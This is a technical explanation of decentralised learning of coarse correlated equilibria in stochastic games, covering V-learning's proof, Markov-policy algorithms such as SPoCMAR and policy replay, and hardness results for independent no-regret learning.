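Two-player zero-sum games don't need the shared seed. We can rescale the rewards to add up to 1 at every step, so the players always earn H in total. If neither can gain more than ε by leaving the shared-seed policy, their best deviations earn at most H + 2ε in total. A deviation's payoff depends only on the opponent's behaviour, so this total stays the same when the players draw separately. They still earn H in total by obeying, so neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating. In Hawk-Dove, by contrast, separate draws reduce the players' combined payoff from 6 to 5.25.

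### Why the players can't just use their final policies

The policies at any single visit may be far from an equilibrium, because low regret limits only how much a player could have gained on average over many visits. Keeping only the action probabilities from the end of training, though simpler, therefore does not guarantee an equilibrium. For example, the Hawk-Dove learners described earlier, who cycle through three joint actions, have no regret, but if they stop at (a1, b1) and keep playing it, either can gain 1 by fighting.

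This limitation also applies to recent versions of V-learning. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* lists the reliance on past policies as a weakness of earlier algorithms, but its own algorithm still outputs the whole sequence of policies from training. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the players behave during training.

### What a deviator can earn

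The proof bounds each player's possible gain separately, so the player's index can be left out. Let D_{h,k}(s) be the most that a player can earn from step h onward if it deviates in state s while the others follow the replay procedure from episode number k. As before, t is the number of visits to s at step h before episode k, and k_i is the episode of visit i. Then

D_{h,k}(s) ≤ max over a of Σ_{i=1}^{t} α_t^i · E_i[ r_h(s, a, a_others) + D_{h+1,k_i}(s′) ].

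Here E_i averages over the actions of the other players, who use their probabilities from visit i, and over the next state s′.

The deviator has to choose its action a before it knows which visit the others have drawn, so the same action applies to the whole sum. The term D_{h+1,k_i}(s′) is computed as if the deviator learned k_i once the step is over, although a real deviator can only guess k_i from what it has seen. Since the others' later behaviour depends on the past only through k_i, a deviator that uses the history can't earn more than the right-hand side. The bound therefore covers history-dependent deviations as well as Markov ones.

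In the earlier coin-flip game, a player who worked out the coin's result at step 1 knew what its opponent would do at step 2. The output policy limits this advantage because the players draw again at every state. In the two-step example, a deviator who knows that the others have moved to episode 4 still doesn't know whether they will replay episode 1 or episode 3 in X. The bandit's regret has to be low at every visit count because a deviator may know k, and each possible k leaves the players with a different number of earlier visits to draw from.

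### The estimates exceed every deviation's value

Let V⁺_{h,k}(s) be the player's value estimate at the start of episode k. The central lemma is that, with high probability,

V⁺_{h,k}(s) ≥ D_{h,k}(s)

for every player, state, step and episode.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game, where both sides are zero. Assume that the inequality holds at step h + 1, and consider a state that the players have visited t ≥ 1 times at step h. Let L be the logarithm of mHSAK/p, where p is the permitted probability of failure. Four changes turn the bound on D_{h,k}(s) into the player's own estimate:

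1. **Use the induction assumption.** Replacing D_{h+1,k_i}(s′) with V⁺_{h+1,k_i}(s′) can only increase the bound. The expression is now the weighted average that the player's best fixed action would have earned over the t visits, with the next state valued by the player's own estimates.
2. **Use the bandit's regret.** The player's actual action probabilities did almost as well as the best fixed action. With the follow-the-regularised-leader method of Jin and colleagues, the shortfall is at most of order √(H³AL/t).
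3. **Replace averages with observations.** The player saw one reward and one next state at each visit, not their averages. This adds an error of order √(H³L/t).
4. **Add the bonuses.** The weighted sum of the bonuses is at least as large as the latest one, which is c · √(H³AL/t). If the constant c is large enough, the bonuses cover both errors.

The result is

Σ_{i=1}^{t} α_t^i · [ r_i + V⁺_{h+1,k_i}(s′_i) + β_i ],

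where r_i and s′_i are the reward and next state that the player observed at visit i. This is exactly V-learning's raw estimate written as a sum over past visits. Capping it at H + 1 − h does no harm because no deviation can earn more than that. If the players have never visited the state, the estimate is still at its maximum and the lemma holds automatically.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the error in the third change, which is a weighted sum of random terms. The inequality allows each term to depend on earlier ones, as long as its mean is zero given everything that came before. This condition holds because the player computed V⁺_{h+1,k_i} before episode k_i began. Each term has magnitude at most about H, so with high probability the weighted sum is at most of order H · √(L · Σ(α_t^i)²). The squared weights add up to at most 2H/t, so the error is at most of order √(H³L/t).

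### What a player earns by obeying

The proof also needs a lower bound on what players earn by following the plan. A high estimate alone doesn't show that the plan is an equilibrium, because a player who follows it might earn far less than the estimate.

Let F_{h,k}(s) be the player's expected reward from step h onward when everyone follows the replay procedure from episode number k. It satisfies an exact equation,

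F_{h,k}(s) = Σ_{i=1}^{t} α_t^i · E_i[ r_h(s, a) + F_{h+1,k_i}(s′) ],

where the joint action a now comes from all the players' probabilities at visit i. There is no maximum because an obedient player makes no choice of its own.

The pessimistic value V⁻ uses the same observations as V⁺ but subtracts the bonuses:

V⁻_{h,k}(s) = max{ 0, Σ_{i=1}^{t} α_t^i · [ r_i + V⁻_{h+1,k_i}(s′_i) − β_i ] }.

Another backward induction shows that V⁻ is at most F with high probability. This argument doesn't compare the player's actions with any others, so it doesn't involve regret, and the bonus only has to cover the chance error. In the work of Jin and colleagues and of Mao and Başar, V⁻ appears only in the proof. Song and colleagues' CCE algorithm computes it during training, which is useful if the players want to check their policy afterwards.

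If the players start from episode k, then, a deviator gains at most V⁺_{1,k}(s_1) − V⁻_{1,k}(s_1). The output policy draws k uniformly, and a deviator who doesn't know k can't do better than one who does. The player's gain from leaving the output policy is therefore at most

(1/K) · Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V⁺_{1,k}(s_1) − V⁻_{1,k}(s_1) ].

### From one step to the whole episode

Let Δ_{h,k} be the difference between V⁺ and V⁻ at the state that the players reached at step h of episode k. Both values use the same observed rewards, so the rewards cancel when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the uncertainty about later steps and the bonuses:

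Δ_{h,k} ≤ Σ_{i=1}^{t} α_t^i · Δ_{h+1,k_i} + 4β_t.

The factor is 4 because one value adds the bonuses and the other subtracts them, and the weighted sum of the bonuses is at most twice the latest bonus. If the players have not visited the state before, the difference between the two values is at most H.

Now add up these inequalities over all K episodes. The difference from a single visit at step h + 1 appears in many later estimates at step h, but its weights in all of them add up to at most 1 + 1/H. Therefore

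Σ_k Δ_{h,k} ≤ (1 + 1/H) · Σ_k Δ_{h+1,k} + 4 · Σ_k β_t + SH,

where the term SH covers first visits. Repeating this for H steps multiplies the errors by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is below e ≈ 2.72. First visits contribute at most e · SH² in total. In the game with five states and twenty steps, that is about 5,400, which adds only about 0.0001 to the average gap over 48 million episodes.

The bonuses are the main part. They shrink as 1/√n after n visits, so, as in the whole-game method, their total is largest when the K visits at a step are spread evenly, here over S states instead of S · ∏A_i combinations. With 48 million visits and five states, an even spread gives a bound of about 31,000 on the sum of the 1/√n terms, whereas it would be about 14,000 if every visit were to the same state. The bound for an even spread is 2√(SK), so the bonuses at one step add up to at most 2√(H³SAKL). Over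 H steps, this is of order √(H⁵SAKL), and dividing by K gives an average gap of order

√(H⁵SAL / K).

### The theorem and its conditions

Jin and colleagues' theorem applies to any stochastic game with m players, S states, H steps, at most A actions per player, rewards between 0 and 1, and a fixed starting state. Choose any number of episodes K and any failure probability p between 0 and 1. If all players run V-learning for K episodes with the bonus above and the follow-the-regularised-leader bandit, then with probability at least 1 − p, the CCE gap of the output policy is at most

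c · √( H⁵SA · log(mHSAK/p) / K ),

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the game. The players therefore reach an ε-approximate CCE after on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Song and colleagues' version has a second term, H⁴S/ε times the cube of the logarithm, which matters less as ε gets smaller. Mao and Başar follow the same proof with their larger bonus. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* again arrives at H⁵SA/ε² for games whose rewards depend on an aggregate of the others' actions.

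The probability 1 − p refers to the training run. With p = 0.01, up to one run in a hundred may produce a policy whose gap exceeds the bound, and the theorem doesn't limit how large that gap can be. After a successful run, the bound holds for every player and every deviation at once. It holds even if the deviator knows the game and the entire training record, as long as the deviation doesn't use the seed. The gap is measured in expected reward, so a player can still regret following the joint policy in a particular episode.

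All players have to run the algorithm because each player's bound depends on its own regret. The algorithm keeps a player's regret low however the others behave. But if one player used a method with high regret, the theorem would no longer rule out a large gain for that player from deviating from the joint policy.

The fixed starting state matters because the proof averages the difference between V⁺ and V⁻ over the states the players actually reached, and the difference can remain large at rarely visited states. Jin and colleagues note that the result also holds if every episode draws its starting state from the same distribution. This case reduces to the fixed one if we add a first step with a single state, from which the game moves at random to one of the original starting states, whatever the players do.

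### Why the number of players hardly matters

The other players affect only the losses that a player's bandit faces, and the regret bound holds for any losses.

The number of episodes depends on the number of players m because the regret and concentration bounds have to hold for all players together. There are mSHK bounds of each kind, one for every player, state, step and possible visit count. Song and colleagues allow each concentration bound to fail with probability at most p/(4mHSK), so the total failure probability for these bounds is at most p/4. The bounds grow only with the square root of the logarithm of one over the failure probability, so the number of episodes grows with the logarithm of m.

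In the game with five states, twenty steps and three actions per player, the logarithm is about 29 when there are two players, 48 million episodes and p = 0.01. With ten players, the logarithm rises by 1.6, so the players need about 6% more episodes, while the number of joint actions rises from 9 to 59,049. With a million players, the logarithm is about 42, so they need roughly 45% more episodes than two players do.

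## Learning a policy that depends only on the current state and step

Every player has to keep its training record to play V-learning's output policy. In the game with five states, twenty steps and three actions per player, the record holds three action probabilities for each step of each episode, so 48 million episodes produce about 2.9 billion numbers per player. A Markov policy for two players needs only nine joint-action probabilities for each of the 100 state-step pairs, or 900 numbers. It is also easier to inspect, because anyone can look up the players' action probabilities for a given state and step.

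For a Markov CCE, Daskalakis and colleagues compare the joint policy only with Markov deviations, while *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* lets a player deviate to any policy, including one that depends on the history. The two conditions are equivalent because a player gains nothing by using the history when the others follow a Markov policy. Farina and colleagues make the same point about stationary Nash equilibria.

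### Why averaging state by state fails

Averaging the players' joint play in V-learning's record separately at each state and step would produce a Markov policy, but it would discard the link between their current and later actions.

Suppose player 1 begins by choosing whether to go or stay. Going leads to state Z with probability 3/4. Staying earns 1/4 immediately and leads to Z with probability 1/4. If the players don't reach Z, the game ends. At Z, each player chooses a or b. If both choose a, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns nothing. If both choose b, player 2 earns 1 and player 1 earns nothing. If their choices differ, neither earns anything.

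Suppose that in half of the training episodes the players would choose a at Z and player 1 goes, while in the other half they would choose b and player 1 stays. Each half is an equilibrium. When the players would choose a, Z is worth 1 to player 1, so going earns 3/4 and staying earns 1/2. When they would choose b, Z is worth 0, so going earns 0 and staying earns 1/4. If the players use a shared seed to pick one half and follow it throughout, player 1 earns 1/2 on average. Always going or always staying would earn player 1 only 3/8 on average.

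Averaging each state separately instead gives a policy with a gap of 1/16. Player 1 now goes half the time. Three-quarters of the visits to Z came from the episodes in which player 1 went, so the players choose a there with probability 3/4. Player 1 still earns 1/2 by following this policy, but would earn 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16 by always going.

Player 1's low regret at the first step doesn't prevent this, because that regret was measured when Z was worth 1 in some episodes and 0 in others. Under the averaged policy, Z is always worth 3/4.

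### The monotone version for zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, averaging works after a small change to V-learning. Jin and colleagues allow the value estimates to fall but never to rise:

V_h(s) ← min{ H + 1 − h, Ṽ_h(s), V_h(s) }

All Nash equilibria of such a game give a player the same value. The estimates stay above that value with high probability, so every decrease makes them more accurate.

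For each state and step, player 1 averages its past policies using V-learning's weights, up to the last episode in which *player 2's* estimate fell. Player 2 does the same using player 1's estimate. Since estimates never rise, the final estimate for the next state is no higher than any estimate that went into the average. Player 2's estimate therefore remains an upper bound on what player 2 could earn against player 1's averaged policy, and vice versa.

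The bound is still H⁵SA/ε² episodes, and each player's policy takes only HSA_i numbers to store, or 300 in the example. The players have to exchange the relevant episode numbers after training, so this version isn't fully decentralised.

In a general-sum game, the value of a state can rise again when the players move to a different equilibrium. If the players above switched from a to b at Z and later switched back, player 1 could again earn 1 there, but its estimate of Z's value would stay near 0.

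### Training the last step first

Daskalakis and colleagues solve the problem by learning the policy for the last step first and working backward. Once the players' policies from step h + 1 onward are fixed, each next state has a fixed value. Averaging their play at step h then gives an approximate CCE, just as it does in a one-shot game. In the example, the players would learn how to play at Z first. If their average play made Z worth 3/4 to player 1, player 1 would then learn to go.

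The players must practise at step h before they have learned how to reach the states there. The SPoCMAR algorithm (Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax) therefore keeps a *policy cover*, which is a collection of joint policies that each reach a particular state at a particular step with reasonable probability. Rmax is an older exploration method that assigns the highest possible reward wherever it lacks data.

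SPoCMAR maintains a list of well-visited state-step pairs, which is empty at first. In each stage, the players do the following:

1. They go through the steps from H back to 1. At step h, they start a new bandit in every state, then play K episodes with each cover policy for that step and K more with random play. In each episode, they follow the chosen policy until step h and let the bandits choose their actions there.
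2. If the current pair is on the list, each bandit receives the same kind of loss as in V-learning, using the values that this stage has just produced for step h + 1. If the pair isn't on the list, the bandit receives the same loss for every action, as if each earned the maximum of H + 1 − h.
3. The new policy at each state copies the frequencies of the joint actions that the players took there during the stage. For listed pairs, a player's value estimate is the average of its reward plus the next state's value. For all other pairs, it is H + 1 − h.
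4. After finishing step 1 of the game, the players try out the complete policy and count how often each state comes up at each step. Any unlisted pair with a frequency of at least p joins the list, and the policy joins the cover for that pair.
5. If no pair has joined, the players stop and output the policy. Otherwise, they begin another stage.

There are only SH pairs, and every stage except the last adds at least one, so the algorithm always stops.

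In the corridor with twenty doors, for an error of 1/2, the threshold p is about 1 in 28,000. During the first stage, every button looks equally good, so the player presses roughly at random. It reaches door 8 about once in 16,000 episodes, often enough to list it, but reaches door 9 only once in 66,000. In the second stage, the pit is worth 0 and the unlisted corridor beyond door 8 has the maximum value, so the player learns to open the first eight doors. Pressing at random from there, it reaches door 16 often enough to list that too. In the third stage, it reaches the end of the corridor. The fourth stage uses the actual reward and adds nothing to the list, so the algorithm stops.

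### What the players share and store

In SPoCMAR, as in V-learning, each player sees only the states and its own actions and rewards. But SPoCMAR needs shared random numbers during training, not just afterward as V-learning does, because its cover policies correlate the players' actions. At each state, the players use a shared number to pick one of the recorded visits to that state, and each repeats the action it took then. They must pick again at every step to keep the policy Markov.

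Two players can replace the recorded visits with a table of nine frequencies per state and step. With ten players, each table would have 59,049 entries, so it may be easier to keep the recorded actions from the final stage. A large enough random sample of them would work almost as well. The policy is Markov in every case, but the players may still have to store training data.

### Why unexplored states don't spoil the equilibrium

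When SPoCMAR stops, some states may remain unexplored, and a player who deviates might be able to reach them. The proof handles this with an auxiliary game that is identical to the real game at listed pairs. At any other pair, every joint action gives all players a reward of 1 and moves them to a state where they receive 1 at every remaining step.

In the final stage, the players visit each listed pair at least J times, where J is of order H⁶A/ε². Their value estimates are then within ε/(4H) of the output policy's true values in the auxiliary game. Because the bandits have low regret, no action at any state beats the estimated value of following the policy by more than ε/(8H). A player who deviates therefore gains at most 5ε/(8H) per step, after adding the estimation errors at the current and next steps, or 5ε/8 over the episode.

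The proof then bounds the CCE gap in the real game by comparing each side of the gap across the two games. A deviator receives no more reward in the real game than in the auxiliary one, where unlisted pairs give the maximum reward. For a player who follows the output policy, the rewards in the two games differ by at most 3ε/16, because SPoCMAR stops only when that policy rarely reaches unlisted pairs. The CCE gap in the real game is therefore at most 13ε/16. A deviator may still be able to reach unexplored states, but it would gain little by doing so even if those states gave the maximum reward.

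### Where the episodes go

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that SPoCMAR finds an ε-approximate Markov CCE, with high probability, in on the order of H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Each part of the design contributes to the total:

| Design choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Visiting every listed pair often enough | H⁶A/ε² |
| Allowing for cover policies that rarely reach their pair | SH²/ε |
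| Running every cover policy for a step | S |
| Training each step separately | H |
| Starting a new stage whenever a pair joins the list | SH |

For the game with five states, twenty steps and three actions per player, and an error of 1, the formula gives 3.8 quadrillion episodes, which is 80 million times V-learning's 48 million. For the corridor, it gives 4.3 quadrillion, while blind guessing succeeds about once in a trillion episodes. The formula gives fewer episodes than guessing needs only when the corridor has at least 29 doors. It overestimates the episodes needed for the corridor because it allows for 42 stages, while the player needs about four.

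Part of the sample requirement comes from a conservative choice of J. Estimating values accurately requires on the order of H⁶/ε² visits per pair, and keeping regret low requires H⁴A/ε². Setting J to H⁶A/ε² satisfies both conditions but is larger than either one requires.

The published derivation also undercounts the episodes used to estimate visit frequencies. Under the paper's settings, these episodes add a term of order H⁵S⁴/ε² to the total. This term exceeds the main one only when S is larger than H⁵A/ε, which is 9.6 million states in the example.

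The third power of 1/ε arises because SPoCMAR collects the same number of visits, J, to every listed pair. A cover policy may reach its pair in only a fraction p of episodes, where p is proportional to ε. SPoCMAR collects all J visits even then, although errors at a rarely visited state have little effect on any player's expected reward.

### Reducing the cost with policy replay

In 2023, *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* reduced the bound to H⁶S²A/ε². Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin independently reached a similar result with a similar algorithm in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*. In the example, this is 4.8 billion episodes, 800,000 times fewer than SPoCMAR's bound but still 100 times V-learning's. (The first of these papers lists SPoCMAR's bound with H¹¹, although the theorem in the April 2022 version has H¹⁰.)

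The improvement relies on *policy replay*, which keeps old policies and uses them to collect new data in every round. All the data for a step then reflect the same behaviour at later steps. The more common *experience replay* reuses old data, which go out of date as the other players learn.

SPoCMAR already learns a policy that depends only on the current state and step. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* develops a more efficient version for games with a linear structure, then adapts it to games with finitely many states. In the linear version, the players keep upper and lower value estimates, so they don't need to divide states into known and unknown. They add a policy to the collection only once their current policies are expected to yield enough new information, and they record how often to repeat it. At the end, they choose the policy with the best certificate,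 based on the difference between the upper and lower estimates at the start of the game.

When it uses bandit algorithms with low swap regret, the tabular algorithm also learns a Markov correlated equilibrium, using on the order of H⁶S²A²/ε² episodes. It was the first method to do so without the number of episodes growing exponentially with the number of players. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extended the linear model to robust games.

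The known lower bound for learning any CCE, which Jin and colleagues give as H³SA/ε², also applies to Markov CCEs. The 2023 upper bound is larger by a factor of H³S, which is 40,000 in the example.

### Games without a last step

The same algorithms can handle discounted games that never end. The players stop each episode after

H = log(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

steps, when the remaining rewards carry at most a fraction ε of the total weight. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is about 230 steps. The players multiply the reward at step h by γ^(h−1) and learn a Markov CCE of the resulting finite game. When they use the policy in the original game, they can act arbitrarily after step H. The method assumes that they can restart the game whenever they choose during training.

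The result has 230 rules per state. A stationary policy would have only one, but finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard.

For SPoCMAR, Daskalakis and colleagues state a bound of order S³A/((1 − γ)¹⁰ε³), up to logarithms. Accounting for the discounted game's scale improves this bound. That scale multiplies total rewards by 1 − γ, which shrinks the finite game's CCE gap by the same factor, so the players need to solve the finite game only to an error of ε/(1 − γ). This changes (1 − γ)¹⁰ to (1 − γ)⁷ in the bound, which means a million times fewer episodes when γ = 0.99.

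For a game with five states and three actions per player, the 2023 bound gives about 110 trillion episodes of 230 steps each. The resulting policy has a gap of at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, with up to 0.1 from learning and up to 0.1 from cutting off the game.

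## What is possible when players share no random seed

V-learning's guarantee applies to a joint policy that the players assemble after training and need a shared seed to carry out. It doesn't bound each player's regret during training. If every player had low regret over the training episodes, those episodes would on average form an approximate CCE, because no player could have earned much more by following one fixed policy throughout. The players could then keep learning independently, without a shared seed and without stopping to extract a policy.

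This second promise is easy to keep if the players may share a seed during training. In a method described by Foster and colleagues, the players run V-learning for the first T^(2/3) of T episodes and play its output policy in the rest. This keeps each player's regret to the order of T^(2/3). The players can also choose the number of V-learning episodes directly. In the game with five states, twenty steps and three actions per player, 192 million episodes of V-learning give a gap of 1/2, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even if a player has the maximum regret of 20 in each of those episodes, its average regret falls to 1 after about 7.5 billion episodes in total.

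Without a shared seed, the players randomise independently, so they follow a product policy in every episode. Foster and colleagues proved that players restricted to such policies cannot, in general, all achieve low regret.

### Equilibria that mix a few product policies

Their proofs concern *sparse* CCEs, which are equal mixtures of a limited number T of product policies. Players who have low regret over T episodes produce a sparse CCE, so achieving low regret is at least as hard as computing one. The hardness therefore also applies to a central computer that knows the whole game and chooses every player's policy, as long as the players randomise independently within each episode.

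Many CCEs are not sparse. Suppose two players repeat Hawk-Dove for 20 steps, and a fresh shared coin flip at each step decides who fights and who gives way. This is a Markov CCE, and backward induction can find it. A mixture of product policies can reproduce it only if each policy fixes the whole sequence of winners in advance, because players who randomised separately would sometimes both fight. There are 2^20 such sequences, so the mixture needs about a million policies. Hawk-Dove also has sparse equilibria, such as one in which the row player always fights and the column player always gives way, but in other games sparse equilibria are hard to find.

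V-learning's output policy is also a mixture of product policies. At each step, the players draw an earlier visit to replay, from options that depend on the step, the state and the current episode number. Fixing every possible draw in advance gives one product policy. Foster and colleagues show that K training episodes produce a mixture of at most K^(KHS+1) such policies. For the example's 48 million episodes, that limit has about 37 billion digits. The players can still use the mixture because the training record describes it compactly and the seed picks one policy from it.

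### How a sparse CCE would reveal a Nash equilibrium

The two-player proof starts from any one-shot game with n actions per player. Foster and colleagues turn it into a stochastic game in which the players repeat the one-shot game about n/2 times. After each round, the state shows each player what the other did, but it doesn't affect later payoffs.

Suppose an algorithm finds a sparse CCE of this game that mixes T product Markov policies. In each round of each policy, the players randomise independently, so their behaviour in that round is a candidate for a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The proof shows that at least one candidate is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

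If none were, one of the two players could gain by switching actions in at least half of the cases. That player doesn't know which of the T policies is in use, but it can work this out from the opponent's actions. It starts by giving all T policies equal weight, and after each round it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the opponent would take the observed action under that policy. For example, suppose there are two policies, and the opponent plays action 1 with probability 80% under the first and 20% under the second. After three rounds of action 1, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of the first policy.

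The deviator then chooses its best action against the weighted forecast. The forecast's error in a round is the largest difference between the forecast and true probabilities of any set of actions. Averaged over R rounds, this error is at most √(log T / R). With T = 1,000,000 policies, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 1,400 rounds. In a long enough game, the deviator can therefore predict its opponent well in most rounds and gain by deviating, so the mixture can't have been a CCE. To find the Nash equilibrium, one only has to check the T candidates in each round.

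Foster and colleagues conclude that, unless PPAD-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms, no polynomial-time method using Markov policies can guarantee both players an average regret that shrinks as a power of the game's size. Under the stronger conjecture that the path-following problem behind PPAD takes exponential time, no such method can guarantee even a small fixed average regret.

### Policies that punish deviators

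The argument fails if the policies can depend on the history. If a player departs from the plan, its opponent can see this from its actions and hold down its payoff for the rest of the episode. Such threats can support a CCE in which no single round is close to a Nash equilibrium.

Foster and colleagues get around this by adding a third player, the "kibitzer", a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the other players and suggests an action. The kibitzer gains whatever that player would have gained by taking the suggestion, and the player loses the same amount. The original payoffs are used only to calculate these transfers. In Hawk-Dove, if both players fight, the kibitzer can suggest that the row player give way, so the kibitzer gains 1 and the row player loses 1. If the row player gives way and the column player fights, no suggestion gains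 the kibitzer more than 0.

The other two players cannot deter the kibitzer with threats, because whatever they do, it can make a suggestion at least as good as a player's current behaviour and so earn at least 0. It can therefore safely infer the policy in use and profit from it, unless the other two often play close to a Nash equilibrium.

With three players and general policies, polynomial-time methods again can't guarantee low regret for every player. This result needs the slightly stronger assumption that PPAD-hard problems have no *randomised* polynomial-time algorithms either, because the search for the Nash equilibrium simulates the kibitzer's random play. Foster and colleagues left open whether the problem is also hard for two players with general policies. The same approach of repeating a one-shot game can't prove hardness there, because Littman and Stone found a polynomial-time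 algorithm for Nash equilibria of infinitely repeated two-player games, and Foster and colleagues note that it can be adapted to a fixed number of rounds.

### Many players in an unknown game

A separate result by Foster and colleagues covers algorithms that have unlimited computing time but don't know the game. Such an algorithm can query a generative model for the rewards and exact transition probabilities of any state and joint action. In games with m + 1 players, it needs 2^Ω(m) queries, meaning at least 2^(cm) for some positive constant c, to find a sparse CCE with an error of order 1/m. The bound holds even when the numbers of states, steps and actions per player are polynomial in m. An algorithm can avoid it only by outputting a mixture of exponentially many policies.

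This bound relies on no unproven conjecture, since Rubinstein had already proved that finding approximate Nash equilibria of one-shot games with m players takes exponentially many payoff queries. With a shared seed, V-learning reaches a CCE in a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically with the number of players, so the seed makes a large difference in games with many players. The bound matters little when the number of players is small and fixed, because an algorithm can estimate the whole game and then search for a sparse CCE. The obstacle is then computing time.

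### V-learning's play during training

The two-player theorem applies to V-learning because its players follow product Markov policies during training and their updates take little computation. If PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, then in some two-player games at least one V-learning player still has substantial regret after any polynomial number of training episodes. Foster and colleagues point out that this answers a question the original V-learning papers left open.

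Changing the bandit algorithm or learning rate can't fix this if the method remains fast. The bandits keep regret low at each state and step, but that regret uses the estimated value of the next state, while regret over an episode depends on the rewards the player later earns. The theorem is about the worst case, so V-learning may still have low regret in many games.

### Low regret against Markov policies only

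Players can achieve more when their regret is measured only against fixed Markov policies, but this measure leaves out what a player could gain by using the past. In the earlier coin-flip game, player 1 averages 1/2 per episode if it ignores the past, but 3/4 if it infers player 2's action from its first reward. Suppose player 2 instead plays action 1 at both steps in odd-numbered episodes and action 2 at both steps in even-numbered ones, while player 1 acts at random.

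Over 1,000 episodes, player 1 earns 500 on average. Any fixed Markov policy would have earned the same, but a policy that uses the first reward would have earned 750. Player 1 therefore has no regret against Markov policies but a regret of 250 against general policies. If player 2's reward is constant, player 2 has no regret of either kind, but the players' average play still has a CCE gap of 1/4.

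Erez and colleagues gave an algorithm that all players can run independently to keep their regret against Markov policies low. A player's regret over an episode is a sum of its regrets at individual states, each weighted by the probability that the comparison policy would reach that state. These weights change as the other players learn. Follow-the-regularised-leader, which works well in V-learning, can fail even if the weights change very little in total. Their algorithm instead uses a form of mirror descent that takes each loss as its prediction of the next. When all players use it, their policies change slowly enough to keep the changes in the weights small.

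If each player learns the exact expected value of all its actions at every state after each episode, its regret after T episodes is at most of order

m H³ √S A² T^(3/4),

up to logarithms. Here S counts a state separately for each step. Halving the average regret takes 16 times as many episodes. For two players in the game with five states, twenty steps and three actions per player, the formula gives about 4 × 10^24 episodes for an average regret of 1. The bound covers swap regret as well.

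For players who see only their own episodes, the regret bound rises to the order of T^(8/9), so halving the bound on average regret takes 512 times as many episodes. Erez and colleagues also have to assume that the players reach every state with at least some fixed positive probability, whatever Markov policies they follow. The corridor with twenty doors violates this condition because a player who always presses wrong buttons never gets past the first door.

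The shifting weights are easier to handle in the single-controller games described earlier, where players can efficiently achieve low regret against stationary policies. Farina and colleagues explain that the controller can choose directly how often to visit each state and take each action there. The controller's payoff is linear in these frequencies, and once they are fixed, each other player's payoff is linear in that player's own policy.

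### Learning more slowly at earlier steps

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, gave an algorithm with low regret against all policies, including those that use the history. This does not contradict the hardness results because the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

(Yorulmaz and colleagues describe the earlier guarantee of Erez and colleagues as limited to games in which players don't affect one another's transitions, and they list efficient learning against Markov policies in general games as an open problem. The 2022 version of Erez and colleagues' theorem has no such limit, and Foster and colleagues don't mention one either.)

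Each player runs mirror descent at every state and step, with smaller step sizes earlier in the game. Early play determines which histories come up later, so changing it slowly keeps the learning problem at later steps nearly stable. For a two-step game and ten million episodes, the step sizes are 10⁻⁴ at the first step and 10⁻¹ at the second, each multiplied by the same constant.

The error rate follows from a balance between three terms. Let η_1 and η_H be the step sizes at the first and last steps, and let r be the ratio of each step size to the next one. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret contains:

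- 1/(η_1 T), because the first step learns slowly
- r, because earlier policies keep changing while later ones learn
- η_H³, because the estimated values change as the policies do

Setting all three equal to r gives η_H = r^(1/3). Each earlier step size is smaller by another factor of r, so η_1 = r^(H − 2/3). The first term then equals r when r^(H + 1/3) = 1/T, and the error is of order

T^(−3/(3H+1)).

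Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 200 episodes for H = 2 and 2 × 10^10 for H = 10. The constants greatly increase these counts because the theorem also raises them to the power (3H + 1)/3. For two players with three actions each and the best common step-size constant, the full formula gives about 210 million episodes for H = 2 and 6 × 10^57 for H = 10.

These figures assume full feedback, in which each player receives the exact expected value of every action at every state. Under partial feedback, players see only their own episodes. They keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes, estimate the action values from those episodes, and then update their policies. They also give every action a small minimum probability. The guarantee requires every state to occur with probability at least κ whenever all players respect this minimum.

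This condition is weaker than the one Erez and colleagues use, but it can still be very demanding. In the corridor, for an error of 1/2, a player who presses each right button with only the minimum probability reaches the end about once in 10^89 episodes. The episode bound is proportional to 1/κ, so it is at least about 10^89. V-learning doesn't need such a condition because it uses exploration bonuses.

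Yorulmaz and colleagues also tested both versions on four small games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game. The CCE gap fell in all four, over 1,000 episodes with full feedback and 500,000 with partial feedback. Every product Markov policy reaches every state in these games with probability at least 0.05, so the tests didn't involve difficult exploration.

### Discounted games

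In a discounted game, the players can ignore everything after a certain step. For a fixed discount factor, the number of steps that matter grows only with log(1/ε), so Yorulmaz and colleagues' bound becomes 1/ε raised to a power of order log(1/ε), up to other factors. This growth is *quasi-polynomial*, faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but slower than exponential.

The table applies the full-feedback formula to a discount factor of 1/2, without its constants. Total rewards range from 0 to 2.

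| Error | Steps that matter | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 2 × 10^8 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 3 × 10^21 |
| 0.001 | 12 | 5 × 10^40 |

Reducing the error tenfold multiplies the number of episodes by about 10^13, and reducing it tenfold again multiplies the number by about 10^19. Under V-learning's bound for a fixed horizon, each tenfold reduction multiplies the number of episodes by 100. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.1, 757 steps matter and the formula gives about 10^985 episodes, so it is informative only for heavily discounted games.

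Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same in general, assuming that the path-following problem behind PPAD takes exponential time. Their proof adapts the repeated game of Foster and colleagues. The number of rounds grows only with log n, where n is the number of actions, so discounting shrinks the last round's payoff by at most a factor polynomial in n. The result covers every fixed rational discount factor, for errors that shrink as a suitable inverse power of the game's size.

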